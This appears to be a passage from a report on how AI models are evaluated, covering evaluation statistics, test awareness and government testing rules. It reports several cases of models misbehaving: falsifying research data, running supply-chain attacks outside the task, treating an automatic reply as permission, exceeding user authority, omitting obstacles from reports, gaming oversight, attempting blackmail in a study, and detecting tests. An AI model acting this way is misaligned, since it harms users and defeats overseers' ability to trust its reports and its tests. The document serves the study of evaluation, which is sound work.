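A model's behaviour shifts with its instructions, tools and setting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in simulated workplaces, with traps such as ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in 18.8% of cases. When OpenAI gave the same model a written policy on when to ask for approval, the rate fell to 8.0%. Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores also came from an unchanged model.

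Developers also replace models within months. Soon after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced a new leading model in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had spent five months building a simulated company network for hacking tests, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the new model broke in on all 12 attempts. The same name can also refer to different versions of a model. For example, the scores OpenAI's card gives for older models may come from later versions of them.

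Developers may train a model towards the test, intentionally or not. OpenAI took some precautions against this. After Astra's training had finished, it built two of its tests of whether the model obeys restrictions. In another test, which tried to trick the model into giving dangerous help, half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of training. But OpenAI also penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks. Any responsible developer would do this, but it could also teach a model to recognise the situations in which testers look for cheating.

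The last difference is that a model may recognise it is being tested. In April 2026, AISI reported putting an open-source agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research.

### Capability as success when the model tries

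In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) explain their "if it tried" definition with an imaginary man called Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. Showing him one vase proves little, because he might guess right. If he fails in a badly lit room, he may still have the skill. If he gets every vase right, he may have memorised those vases or be picking out the damaged ones, which happen to be the forgeries.

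Their full definition allows for all of this. A model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across many examples whenever its output is best explained as directed at doing X. The background conditions include the prompt and the software around the model. A model counts as "trying" whenever this explanation fits best, so the definition doesn't require it to have intentions.

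To check whether a model is trying, testers can change the input and see how the output changes. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, and stay the same when the tester rewords the question as "the sum of 23 and 34". A model told to answer 57 to everything fails the first check. Harding and Sharadin recommend registering the check in advance, discarding the answers that fail it, and counting successes among the rest.

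METR did something similar when it left out GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts. Harding and Sharadin warn that a result becomes less reliable as testers discard more answers, and METR's very wide interval is consistent with that.

By this definition, it is much easier to show that a model can do something than that it can't. Testers can establish a capability by finding one set of conditions under which the model reliably succeeds. To establish that the capability is missing, they would have to show that the model fails under every set of conditions, including with prompts and tools that nobody has invented yet. They can reasonably stop after a serious search, but someone has to decide what counts as serious.

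Harding and Sharadin also think that some capabilities may never have a good benchmark, because nobody can write down in advance what would count as success. Their examples include making new scientific discoveries and designing new pathogens, which are very close to the capabilities in Anthropic's research and weapons thresholds. This may be part of why Anthropic found it so hard to turn those thresholds into fixed tests.

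### Propensities as dispositions

An alignment test measures what the model tries to do, so discarding the runs where it tried something else would discard the evidence. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) treats both capabilities and propensities as dispositions, which are stable features that link conditions to behaviour. A glass, for example, is fragile even if it never breaks, because it would break if someone dropped it.

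To measure a disposition, testers propose which conditions affect the behaviour, measure those conditions separately from the behaviour, and vary them to see how the probability of the behaviour changes. To measure how fragile a type of glass is, they might propose that the height of the drop matters, measure it with a ruler, and drop many glasses from different heights to plot a curve of the probability of breaking against height. Saying that a model breaks rules 12% of the time is incomplete without the test conditions, just as a breakage rate for the glass is incomplete without the height.

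Voudouris and colleagues say that benchmark averages and item response theory both skip these steps. An average mixes results from all the conditions. Item response theory estimates how difficult each question is, but it does so from the same answers it is meant to explain.

Many bad outcomes come from having too much or too little of a tendency. An agent can be useless because it gives up at the first obstacle, or dangerous because it pushes past every refusal. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* accounts for both kinds of failure by giving tasks intervals on a propensity scale. If nothing else affects a task, a model should succeed when its position on the scale is inside the interval and fail when it is above or below it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* reports that adding propensities to capabilities improved predictions of how models would perform.

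Researchers had already argued over alignment tests that skipped these steps. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a July 2025 report in which AISI complained that many tests of whether models secretly work against people relied on anecdotes and had no hypotheses or control conditions. In one well-known study, Anthropic's researchers got models to attempt blackmail in a fictional office. One of the researchers explained that they had kept removing the model's other options until the harmful one looked best.

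The researchers defended this as a way to find out what could go wrong, and they were open about their method. By Harding and Sharadin's standard, they had found conditions under which a model would show the behaviour. José Orallo of Cambridge University, also one of Voudouris's co-authors, told Transformer that testers should ask how likely the behaviour is and what makes it more likely. AISI's researchers have since started to write down hypotheses about models' abilities and tendencies before designing experiments.

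Testers can fix a list of hypotheses in advance, but the list covers only the conditions they have thought of. The account also assumes that a disposition is stable. Testers would have to check the curve again whenever a developer retrained the model.

### Several explanations for good behaviour

Psychologists learn a lot from how people behave in experiments because decades of research have narrowed down the likely explanations. They also know roughly how attention, motivation and the limits of memory affect the results. *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that people who test language models, by contrast, know little about which strategies a model has learned or how details such as prompt formatting affect it, so the same behaviour fits many explanations.

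The framework rests on Bayes' rule. Suppose a tester is comparing two explanations for a model's good behaviour, that it follows the rules everywhere (A) and that it follows them only when it recognises a test (B). Then

odds of A over B after the test = odds before × P(results if A) ÷ P(results if B).

Suppose a model completes 3,000 test runs without breaking a rule. It could be type A, which always follows the rules, or type B, which follows them only when it recognises a test. If a type B model recognises every test, both types are certain to produce a clean record, so the result doesn't change the odds between them. If a type B model fails to recognise one test in 1,000, and breaks the rules each time that happens, its chance of a clean record is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The clean record then multiplies the odds of A over B by about 20. The strength of the evidence depends on how often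 a type B model would fail to recognise a test, which nobody knows.

The ICML paper concludes that researchers should give more weight to evidence from inside the model, which could separate explanations that predict the same behaviour. This seems right in principle, but researchers would first have to show that an internal signal really meant "this is a test", and behaviour is one of the main ways to check. OpenAI is investigating monitoring based on a model's internal activity, because Astra's written reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than its predecessors' did.

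### How much a clean record proves

Statisticians have a simple rule for tests that find no failures. If a model fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is

p ≈ 3/n.

If a model completes 3,000 test runs without failing, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. A widely used agent that does a million tasks a day could still fail up to about 1,000 times a day.

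The rule also applies only to conditions like those in the test. Suppose a share u of real use falls outside them. In the worst case, the model fails every time there, so

worst-case failure rate ≈ (1 − u) × 3/n + u.

| Clean runs | Upper limit if the test covers all real use | Worst case if 5% of real use is untested |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 5.95% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5.01% |

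If 5% of use is untested, running the same test ten times as often hardly lowers the upper limit on the overall failure rate, because the model could still fail every time in the untested settings. A model that did so would be very unusual. If it failed 2% of the time there, the limit after 3,000 clean runs would be about 0.2%. But the 2% has to come from an argument that the untested settings resemble the tested ones, because none of the runs took place in the untested settings.

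The Astra card reports a test in which Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. By the rule of 3/n, its failure rate with that prompt is below 0.015%. The rate measured with the original prompt was 11 times that limit. The limit is sound for the second prompt, but someone who had tested only that prompt would have badly underestimated how often Astra falsifies data with the original one.

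Repeated runs are often not independent either. If the 3,000 runs consist of 100 attempts at each of 30 scenarios, and a model either always or never fails in a given scenario, the testers have only 30 independent results. Their upper limit on the share of scenarios that cause failure is about 10%.

Testers also have to notice the failures. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, with Astra and then Sol taking over at the last step and another model simulating the tools. An AI monitor labelled misbehaviour and found no cases at the most serious level, where a harmful act is part of a wider plan. This puts an upper limit on the rate of about 1 in 18,000 if the monitor catches every case, and 1 in 9,000 if it catches half. At the next level down, which includes deleting data without approval, the monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times, a difference too large to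 put down to chance.

Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI expanded the card's warning that finding no failures in these tests doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings. The warning is correct and would have been more useful to readers on the day of release.

### When the model suspects a test

Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2025 that the rate of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, rose from 2% to 20.6% during one OpenAI training run. OpenAI's card for Astra gives several more recent figures, which count only the runs in which a model mentioned in its private reasoning that it might be in a test.

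| Test | Model | Runs with stated awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Original coding tasks by OpenAI staff | Several models | 0.76% |
| The same tasks, replayed | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| The same tasks, replayed | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo's tests, extra-high effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's tests, extra-high effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests, maximum effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |

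Apollo had three days to test Astra and found low rates of misbehaviour. Because the time was short and Astra often showed awareness of being tested, Apollo concluded that these low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, a limit few evaluators state so plainly.

OpenAI ran two checks on whether test awareness explained why Astra had fewer serious flags than Sol on the replayed tasks. First, it excluded the tasks where either model mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. Second, it asked Sol to distinguish the replayed tasks from the originals. Sol mistook Astra's replay for the original 42.6% of the time, where 50% would be chance. Both results suggest that test awareness doesn't explain the difference. But the first check misses any awareness that Astra didn't write down, and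 the second relied on a weaker model, which may have overlooked clues that Astra would notice.

If a model can recognise a test without saying so, clean runs could be much weaker evidence than they appear. If it misbehaves only when it hasn't recognised the test, only the runs where it hasn't count as evidence. If it recognises the test in 50.6% of 3,000 clean runs, about 1,480 count, and the upper limit on its misbehaviour rate rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. If it recognises the test in 99% of them, only 30 count, and the limit is about 10%. OpenAI found that Astra can control what it writes in its private reasoning better than Sol can, so the share of runs in which it states awareness could be well below the share in which it is aware.

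A model's awareness of being tested does not always affect the result. OpenAI separately counts "oversight gaming", in which a model reasons about how people will grade or monitor it and acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test was meant to show. OpenAI suggests treating tests where models reason about their grading much like contaminated ones. The comparison is useful because in both cases the score is real but is evidence of something else. OpenAI used another name for oversight gaming in its previous card, and revised this section six days after publication.

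The trend toward greater evaluation awareness seems to be continuing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement that the newer Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. He concludes that, unless OpenAI changes course, future versions will always detect when they are being tested. The figures vary too much between tests to support that conclusion, but evaluators would be unwise to assume that future versions won't detect testing.

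### Two tests that put the same models in opposite order

A ranking is often more reliable than a score, but two tests of whether models stay within their task gave opposite rankings.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attacked a planted target outside the task | 55.4% | 0% |
| AISI: completed a simulated attack outside the task | 6.3% | 29.2% |

After the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI designed a test that gave models very hard hacking exercises and planted an easier target nearby that they were not supposed to touch. AISI also gave models difficult hacking exercises, but it simulated everything they touched and made it look as though someone had left internet access on by accident. It counted how often a model completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people's programs rely on. AISI had switched off the filters that normally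 block this behaviour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack.

Skill may explain some of the difference, since completing an attack takes ability as well as inclination and Astra is the better hacker. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than the other two models, so skill can't be the whole explanation. The tests may also measure different tendencies. A model could have learned not to touch equipment that belongs to an exercise without learning to leave strangers' software alone.

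The wording of the instructions had a large effect. In results that AISI supplied for OpenAI's card, Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out. These are two points on the kind of curve that Voudouris and colleagues want. The difference between 12% and the 29.2% that AISI published later in the month is far too large to be due to chance, so the two results must differ in set-up or in what AISI counted.

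Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its own judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. If AISI had chosen asking for permission as its main outcome, Astra would have ranked as the best behaved of the three.

AISI considers the model's awareness of the simulation the main limitation of its results. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes spotted flaws in it. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the test could make it look more dangerous than it is, and the 29.2% is weak evidence of what it would do outside the simulation. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting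 outside their task. A model that makes this mistake could harm real people. AISI itself has reported that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its routine tests.

AISI based its test on cases that had already happened, and OpenAI planted its target in response to its own incident. This makes the tests realistic but limits each one to a failure that people already know about. AISI calls finding entirely new kinds of failure an urgent, open technical question.

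### The bar that GPT-6.1 Astra missed

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but shelved it in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what its users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what it had done.

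Neither Rai nor Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* mentions a published rule that the model failed, and Jain spoke of a trade-off without giving a number. OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds concern capabilities, so they set no limit on how often an agent may exceed its authority. The GPT-6 Astra card mainly compares the model's alignment results with those of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI may have judged GPT-6.1 the same way, by requiring a new model to be no worse than the one before. Digital Trends says that OpenAI plans to investigate the cause of the "regression", which fits this reading but doesn't confirm it.

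A rule of "no worse than the last model" would be easy to state in advance, and both models can take the same tests. OpenAI had updated some of its alignment tests by 22 September and published GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions, so it had a baseline. But if the last model was unsafe, the next one can pass and still be unsafe. The rule also needs to cover models that improve in one way and get worse in another. GPT-6.1 was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks without giving up, but Jain said it was hard to find the right balance between persistence and staying within limits. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* describes this kind of trait with an interval.

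OpenAI gave up a planned launch because of these results, so its standard was high enough to stop a release. But that decision is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI accepted in its next models. According to the card that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.1, which OpenAI held back, had also been worse at telling users what it had done. The newer models' failing may well be milder, and GPT-6.1 had other problems. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI held GPT-6.2 to the same standard or a lower one.

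This would matter even more if a government wanted to block a release, because the company could challenge the decision in court. Transformer quotes a January 2024 warning from Apollo that evaluations could not yet withstand the scrutiny of such a challenge.

### Modelling the variation

Someone who favours fixed standards could reply that variation is not a new problem. Regnault's glass varied too, and he dealt with it by measuring the effect. Several researchers want to do the same for AI models, as does NIST, the US standards agency, with its statistical models.

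Jo and Wilson extend the simple theory of test scores with terms for influences that aren't random:

observed score = true score + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error.

The true score can be separated from the effect of wording by assuming that wording effects average out to zero over all the natural ways of asking a question. Benchmarks usually include only one wording of each question, so these effects can't average out. For the 100-question chemistry test, testers could write five versions of each question and average the scores. This would give a fair estimate of how the model does on chemistry questions as people normally ask them.

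In ADeLe, a method from Zhou and colleagues (2025), raters use written guidelines to mark how much of each ability a task demands. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of tasks that demand reasoning at level 3 and on half of those at level 4. If a new task demands level 4 and nothing else about it is difficult, the model should have about an even chance of success. Because the ratings don't depend on which models passed, ADeLe avoids the problem that Voudouris and colleagues find in item response theory. It also works well when models are replaced quickly, because testers can measure each new model on the same scales. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* extends the method to propensities.

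Both methods suit claims about averages over stated conditions, such as how often a model will answer a certain kind of question correctly. They help much less with rare acts. Suppose a model never breaks a rule under 99 of 100 wordings, and breaks it half the time under the last one. Its average failure rate is 0.5%, which is accurate if users pick wordings at random, but an attacker will look for the one that works. Testers who tried ten of the wordings at random would have a 90% chance of missing that one. Their results would then contain no failures, so a curve fitted to them would not reveal the problem.

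The methods also can't cover a condition that nobody has rated or varied. Testers could usefully add a scale for how much a task looks like a test, and see whether misbehaviour rises as the signs of testing disappear. But real use is at the end of the scale, where there are no such signs. If testers can't build tasks that realistic, they have to assume that the trend continues. METR's figures for very high success rates depend on the same kind of assumption.

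For the conditions that testers do know about, they can combine test results with records of real use:

overall failure rate = sum of (share of real use under each condition × failure rate under that condition).

If Astra attacks outside targets in 12% of runs when its instructions are vague and the exercise is very hard, and one real task in 1,000 is like that, those tasks add 120 attacks per million tasks to its overall rate. A developer could write down this formula, the list of conditions and the highest acceptable total before testing a new model. It would have to estimate each condition's share of real tasks from how people used earlier models, and correct those estimates once people started using the new one.

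## Testing rules from standards bodies and governments

A developer that voluntarily writes down its own conditions and failure limits can also change them. Governments and standards bodies have begun to publish testing rules that developers don't control. Such a rule can fix a procedure (how to run a test), a pass mark (which result is good enough) or an assessor (who runs the test and judges the result). Most official texts so far fix parts of the procedure. A US executive order also provides for a pass mark that the public can't see.

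### NIST's draft on benchmarks

In January 2026, NIST published a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as voluntary guidance, mainly for technical staff who test language models with benchmarks that software can score. Comments closed on 31 March, and NIST doesn't seem to have issued a final version since. Other standards writers were still citing the draft in July.

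According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), evaluators following the draft should begin by documenting what they want to measure and how they will use the results. They should also record whether each benchmark measures that property directly or by proxy, report confidence intervals, and claim only what the benchmark supports. A company that did all this for the chemistry test would have its claim, construct and protocol in writing, but it would still have chosen all three itself and could set the pass mark wherever it liked.

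NIST asked commenters which of its practices were established and which were only emerging, so it evidently wasn't sure how much experts agreed on them.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft relies too heavily on accuracy, because two AI agents can both succeed 70% of the time and be very different to work with. One might always fail the same three tasks in ten, so its owner can identify those tasks and avoid using the agent for them. The other might have a 70% chance of success on every task, so it would get any given task right five times in a row only 17% of the time. Evaluators can't distinguish the two agents by running the benchmark only once.

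The draft treats the number of runs per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, whereas the Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks. They also found that errors in answer keys distort some measures of reliability more than they distort accuracy, since an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the key is wrong.

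The Princeton researchers would like AI evaluation to follow the example of aviation, where a system has to meet a reliability target that depends on how bad its failure would be. Rudner's argument requires a pass mark of this kind. NIST could hardly put one in a general guide, because one buyer might use a benchmark to choose a study aid and another might use the same benchmark to choose a laboratory adviser.

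### What evaluators may change as they go

*Best Practice*, a July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is more explicit about changes during testing. The Network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the US and the UK. They wrote it for outside evaluators who run existing benchmarks.

The Network tells evaluators to define the construct precisely and in advance. It then lets them refine their prompts, for example to stop a model from refusing harmless questions, and refine the scoring rubric after seeing early answers. For each change, they should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results.

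The Network also recommends splitting the questions into three sets, because a record alone wouldn't stop an evaluator from trying prompts until the score looked right. Evaluators explore with a handful of questions, tune their prompts and settings on 70–80%, and report results only from the remaining 20–30%, which they mustn't look at while tuning. The Network calls ignoring this separation one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

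Splitting the questions makes the final result less precise. If the chemistry testers keep 25 of their 100 questions for the final result, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about 12 points, compared with about 6 for the full set. The split percentages are only a rule of thumb, and someone with thousands of questions could tune on a much smaller share.

Splitting also wouldn't have prevented the biased recheck of the chemistry answer key. Evaluators can use the tuning questions to settle general marking rules, such as how to treat a half-right answer. But if the key is wrong for question 60, only someone looking at question 60 will notice. When such an error turns up in the final results, the Network would have the evaluator document it, consider rerunning the affected part, and record the fix. It doesn't require the evaluator to recheck the answers marked right as well as those marked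 wrong.

The Network has a sensible answer to disputes like the one over ARC-AGI-3. It says testers should always score every model the same way, but may vary prompts and settings when the aim is to find out what each model can do. Under that rule, both of Astra's scores could be legitimate, as long as the testers said beforehand what each score was meant to measure.

The glossary lists preregistration as best practice, but the step-by-step instructions don't include it. Under the glossary's definition, evaluators should agree on the experiments, and even draft the report of the results, before they start setting up the model. Drafting the report is useful because it makes people decide what each result would mean. But the definition is weaker than the medical one because it doesn't require anyone outside the team to hold a dated copy, so outsiders must take the evaluators' word for when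 they wrote it.

The Network excludes from its scope the interpretation of results, tests of agents, propensities and safeguards, and studies of how much AI helps people. That leaves out METR's long tasks, Apollo's alignment tests and Active Site's laboratory trial, where evaluators have had the most trouble deciding what counts as enough evidence. The Network warns about cheating and evaluation awareness, but has no rule for scoring a run in which a model cheats. It also admits that measuring awareness that a model doesn't put into words is an open research problem.

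### Accuracy on these questions or on questions like them

NIST's companion report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), addresses a narrower problem and makes more progress on it. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on all the questions that might have been in the set. People report both under the same name.

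Suppose a model taking the chemistry test always gets 80 of the 100 questions right, and has an even chance on each of the other 20. Its benchmark accuracy is 90%. A single run may give a slightly different figure, depending on its luck with those 20 questions. Its generalised accuracy is less certain, because another 100 questions might have contained more or fewer that it finds hard. The two margins of error are

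margin for these questions = 1.96 × √(W/nk)

margin for all such questions = 1.96 × √(B/n + W/nk),

where n is the number of questions and k is the number of runs per question. W measures how much the model's answers to the same question vary between runs, and B measures how much its chance of success varies between questions. Here W is 0.05 and B is 0.04.

| Runs per question | Margin for these 100 questions | Margin for all such questions |
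|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 points | 5.9 points |
| 10 | 1.4 points | 4.2 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 3.9 points |

Repeating the test many times removes the random variation in the answers, but testers can reduce the remaining 3.9 points of uncertainty only by writing more questions.

This affects the pass mark. An average of 83 over ten runs would be enough to show that a model gets at least 80% of these particular 100 questions right. But the company's claim was about first-year chemistry questions in general, and the pass mark for that claim was 88 after one run. More runs wouldn't lower that mark at all for a model that answers each question the same way every time.

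NIST's summary, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions without differing significantly on the wider population of questions. A buyer who wants to know which model is better at chemistry could therefore pick the wrong one, or see a difference where there is none, because of which questions the benchmark happened to include.

Keller and colleagues recommend a generalised linear mixed model, a statistical method closely related to item response theory. It treats the questions' difficulties as random draws from a wider population. The method requires more assumptions than simple averaging, including this one, but it usually gives a narrower margin of error for generalised accuracy. They tried it on 22 AI models and three benchmarks.

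The method also reveals patterns that average scores don't show. According to NIST, a group of models scored about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid, but they answered each table question more consistently from run to run. The Princeton researchers want evaluators to report this kind of difference. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Either models and people struggle with different things, or the writers' ratings were poor.

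Generalised accuracy still depends on what counts as a similar question. Nobody drew GPQA's questions at random from a list of all graduate-level science questions, because there is no such list. The calculation also doesn't show whether the population of questions behind the benchmark resembles a buyer's own. NIST says no single formula suits every case, and leaves the evaluator to choose the kind of accuracy and state the choice.

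### Tests made to order and tests kept hidden

NIST is also trying two opposite approaches to choosing the test itself. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft from August that gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own assessments. NIST's reason is that people use AI in so many different ways. A hospital and a bank could both follow the method properly and get results that can't be compared.

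In AITE, a programme launched in July, NIST supplies the data and metrics and does the scoring itself. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST keeps the test data hidden from the models and will start with models that handle both images and text. The results should be much easier to compare and harder to inflate by training on the test. But they will cover tasks that NIST chose, which may not be the ones that matter to a hospital.

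Keeping a benchmark's questions secret doesn't establish what its scores mean. In late October, the company Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark developed with NIST's AI centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that DualChem has 600 questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes, and that Scale withheld the data so that models couldn't have seen the questions beforehand. Accuracy was generally about 50% across roughly 30 models, and about 67% for the best. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous.

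Scale wants DualChem to indicate how much a novice could gain from a model, but written answers have the limits that led Active Site to run its laboratory trial. Nobody has established how dangerous a model that scores 67% is, so a government that used DualChem to restrict a model would have to defend its own pass mark.

Guidance on this may be coming. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments until 22 February on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI.)

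### Three requirements in the European code

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Network notes that Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

A test has internal validity if its result is true under the test's own conditions and isn't caused by a flaw in the method. SWE-bench Verified lacked internal validity wherever a correct repair failed because it used a different function name. A test has external validity if its result also holds in real use, which is doubtful when a model behaves well only after recognising a test. A result is reproducible if another team can get the same result with the same model and method. Nobody outside OpenAI can now do this for METR's figure on the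 first version of GPT-4, because that version has been withdrawn.

These requirements can conflict. An agent tested on live websites faces realistic conditions, but the sites may have changed by the time anyone repeats the test. A frozen copy of the sites solves that problem but makes it easier for the agent to notice that it is being tested. The evaluator has to decide how to balance realism against repeatability.

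The Code is stricter than NIST's guides because signatories must show that their evaluations have these qualities. But a valid evaluation doesn't mean that the model is safe. The Code lets each developer define the levels of risk it will accept, and therefore which results are good enough.

### A threshold the public can't see

Under Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, the government sets the testing threshold instead of the company. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the order has national-security officials build a classified set of tests for hacking ability. A model that reaches a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to the model before they release it to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure.

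The order provides for a procedure, a pass mark and an assessor, but developers take part voluntarily, and a model that reaches the threshold can still be released. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House called its framework for testing advanced models final on 3 August but didn't disclose the document, the metrics or when companies would begin using it.

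The Federation of American Scientists objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the threshold is badly chosen, nobody outside can notice. The director could also change the threshold after seeing a model's results, and outsiders couldn't tell, though nothing suggests this has happened.

The NSA has good reasons to keep the tasks secret, since developers could train on them and attackers could learn which weaknesses most worry the agency. Those reasons don't apply to the date the NSA last changed the threshold. It could leave a dated copy of each version with an outside body with security-cleared staff, and publish only the dates. The public would then know whether a threshold was older than the model it was applied to, without learning anything useful for an attack.

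The Federation of American Scientists goes further and proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Outside assessment would catch some technical errors but slow the process. However, the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the centres, so the assessors would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

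### Who does the assessing

NIST's AI centre, the main US government body for testing AI, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The centre, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. Two unnamed former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

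The November draft on uplift shows that the centre still issues guidance. But in August, members of Congress were asking about its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. Testing guidance is of limited use to the public if the government keeps its own test results private.

Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on the reliability study in the Princeton comment, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world, even for a task as simple as booking a flight. A test that checks only the final booking can miss a serious mistake made earlier in the process.

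Another proposal specifies who chooses the tester but not what the test is. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI safety claims rely entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from firms they select. "Entirely" is too strong, since the UK's AISI published its own results on Astra, but even AISI needs companies to give it early access. The memo proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers who opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit.

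Assignment matters even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each of five auditors has a 20% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that can quietly go from one to the next until somebody passes the model will succeed with probability

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%.

With one assigned auditor, the chance of passing stays at 20%. Repeating audits until one passes is the same problem as measuring many outcomes and publishing the best one. Requiring disclosure of every audit would also help, because readers could see the failures that came before the pass.

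An early version of California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers. These organisations would have written much of the detailed standard, so they could have updated it quickly. But if developers could choose their certifier, the organisations might have competed for them by setting weaker requirements.

A competent, independent, accredited auditor may still be unable to say whether a model is safe enough, because accreditation covers the auditor's methods and not the level of risk that society should accept. In the car industry, which both the Associated Press and the Federation of American Scientists use as a comparison, the government sets safety standards as well as running crash tests.

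### How much evidence policy should wait for

These texts are cautious partly because the science of evaluation is still developing. In January 2024, Apollo Research called for a "science of evals" because tests were too immature for how much policy was relying on them. Two years later, NIST still described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". A government that waits for mature tests before making binding rules could therefore wait a long time.

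Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2025 that AI policy should rest on evidence, and that governments should also use policy to produce more of it, for example by encouraging tests before release and protecting outside researchers who look for faults. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell focused instead, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), on the risk that a high bar for evidence delays protection, as it did when tobacco companies kept calling for more research. Developers hold much of the relevant evidence, so a government that waits for it before regulating may never get it.

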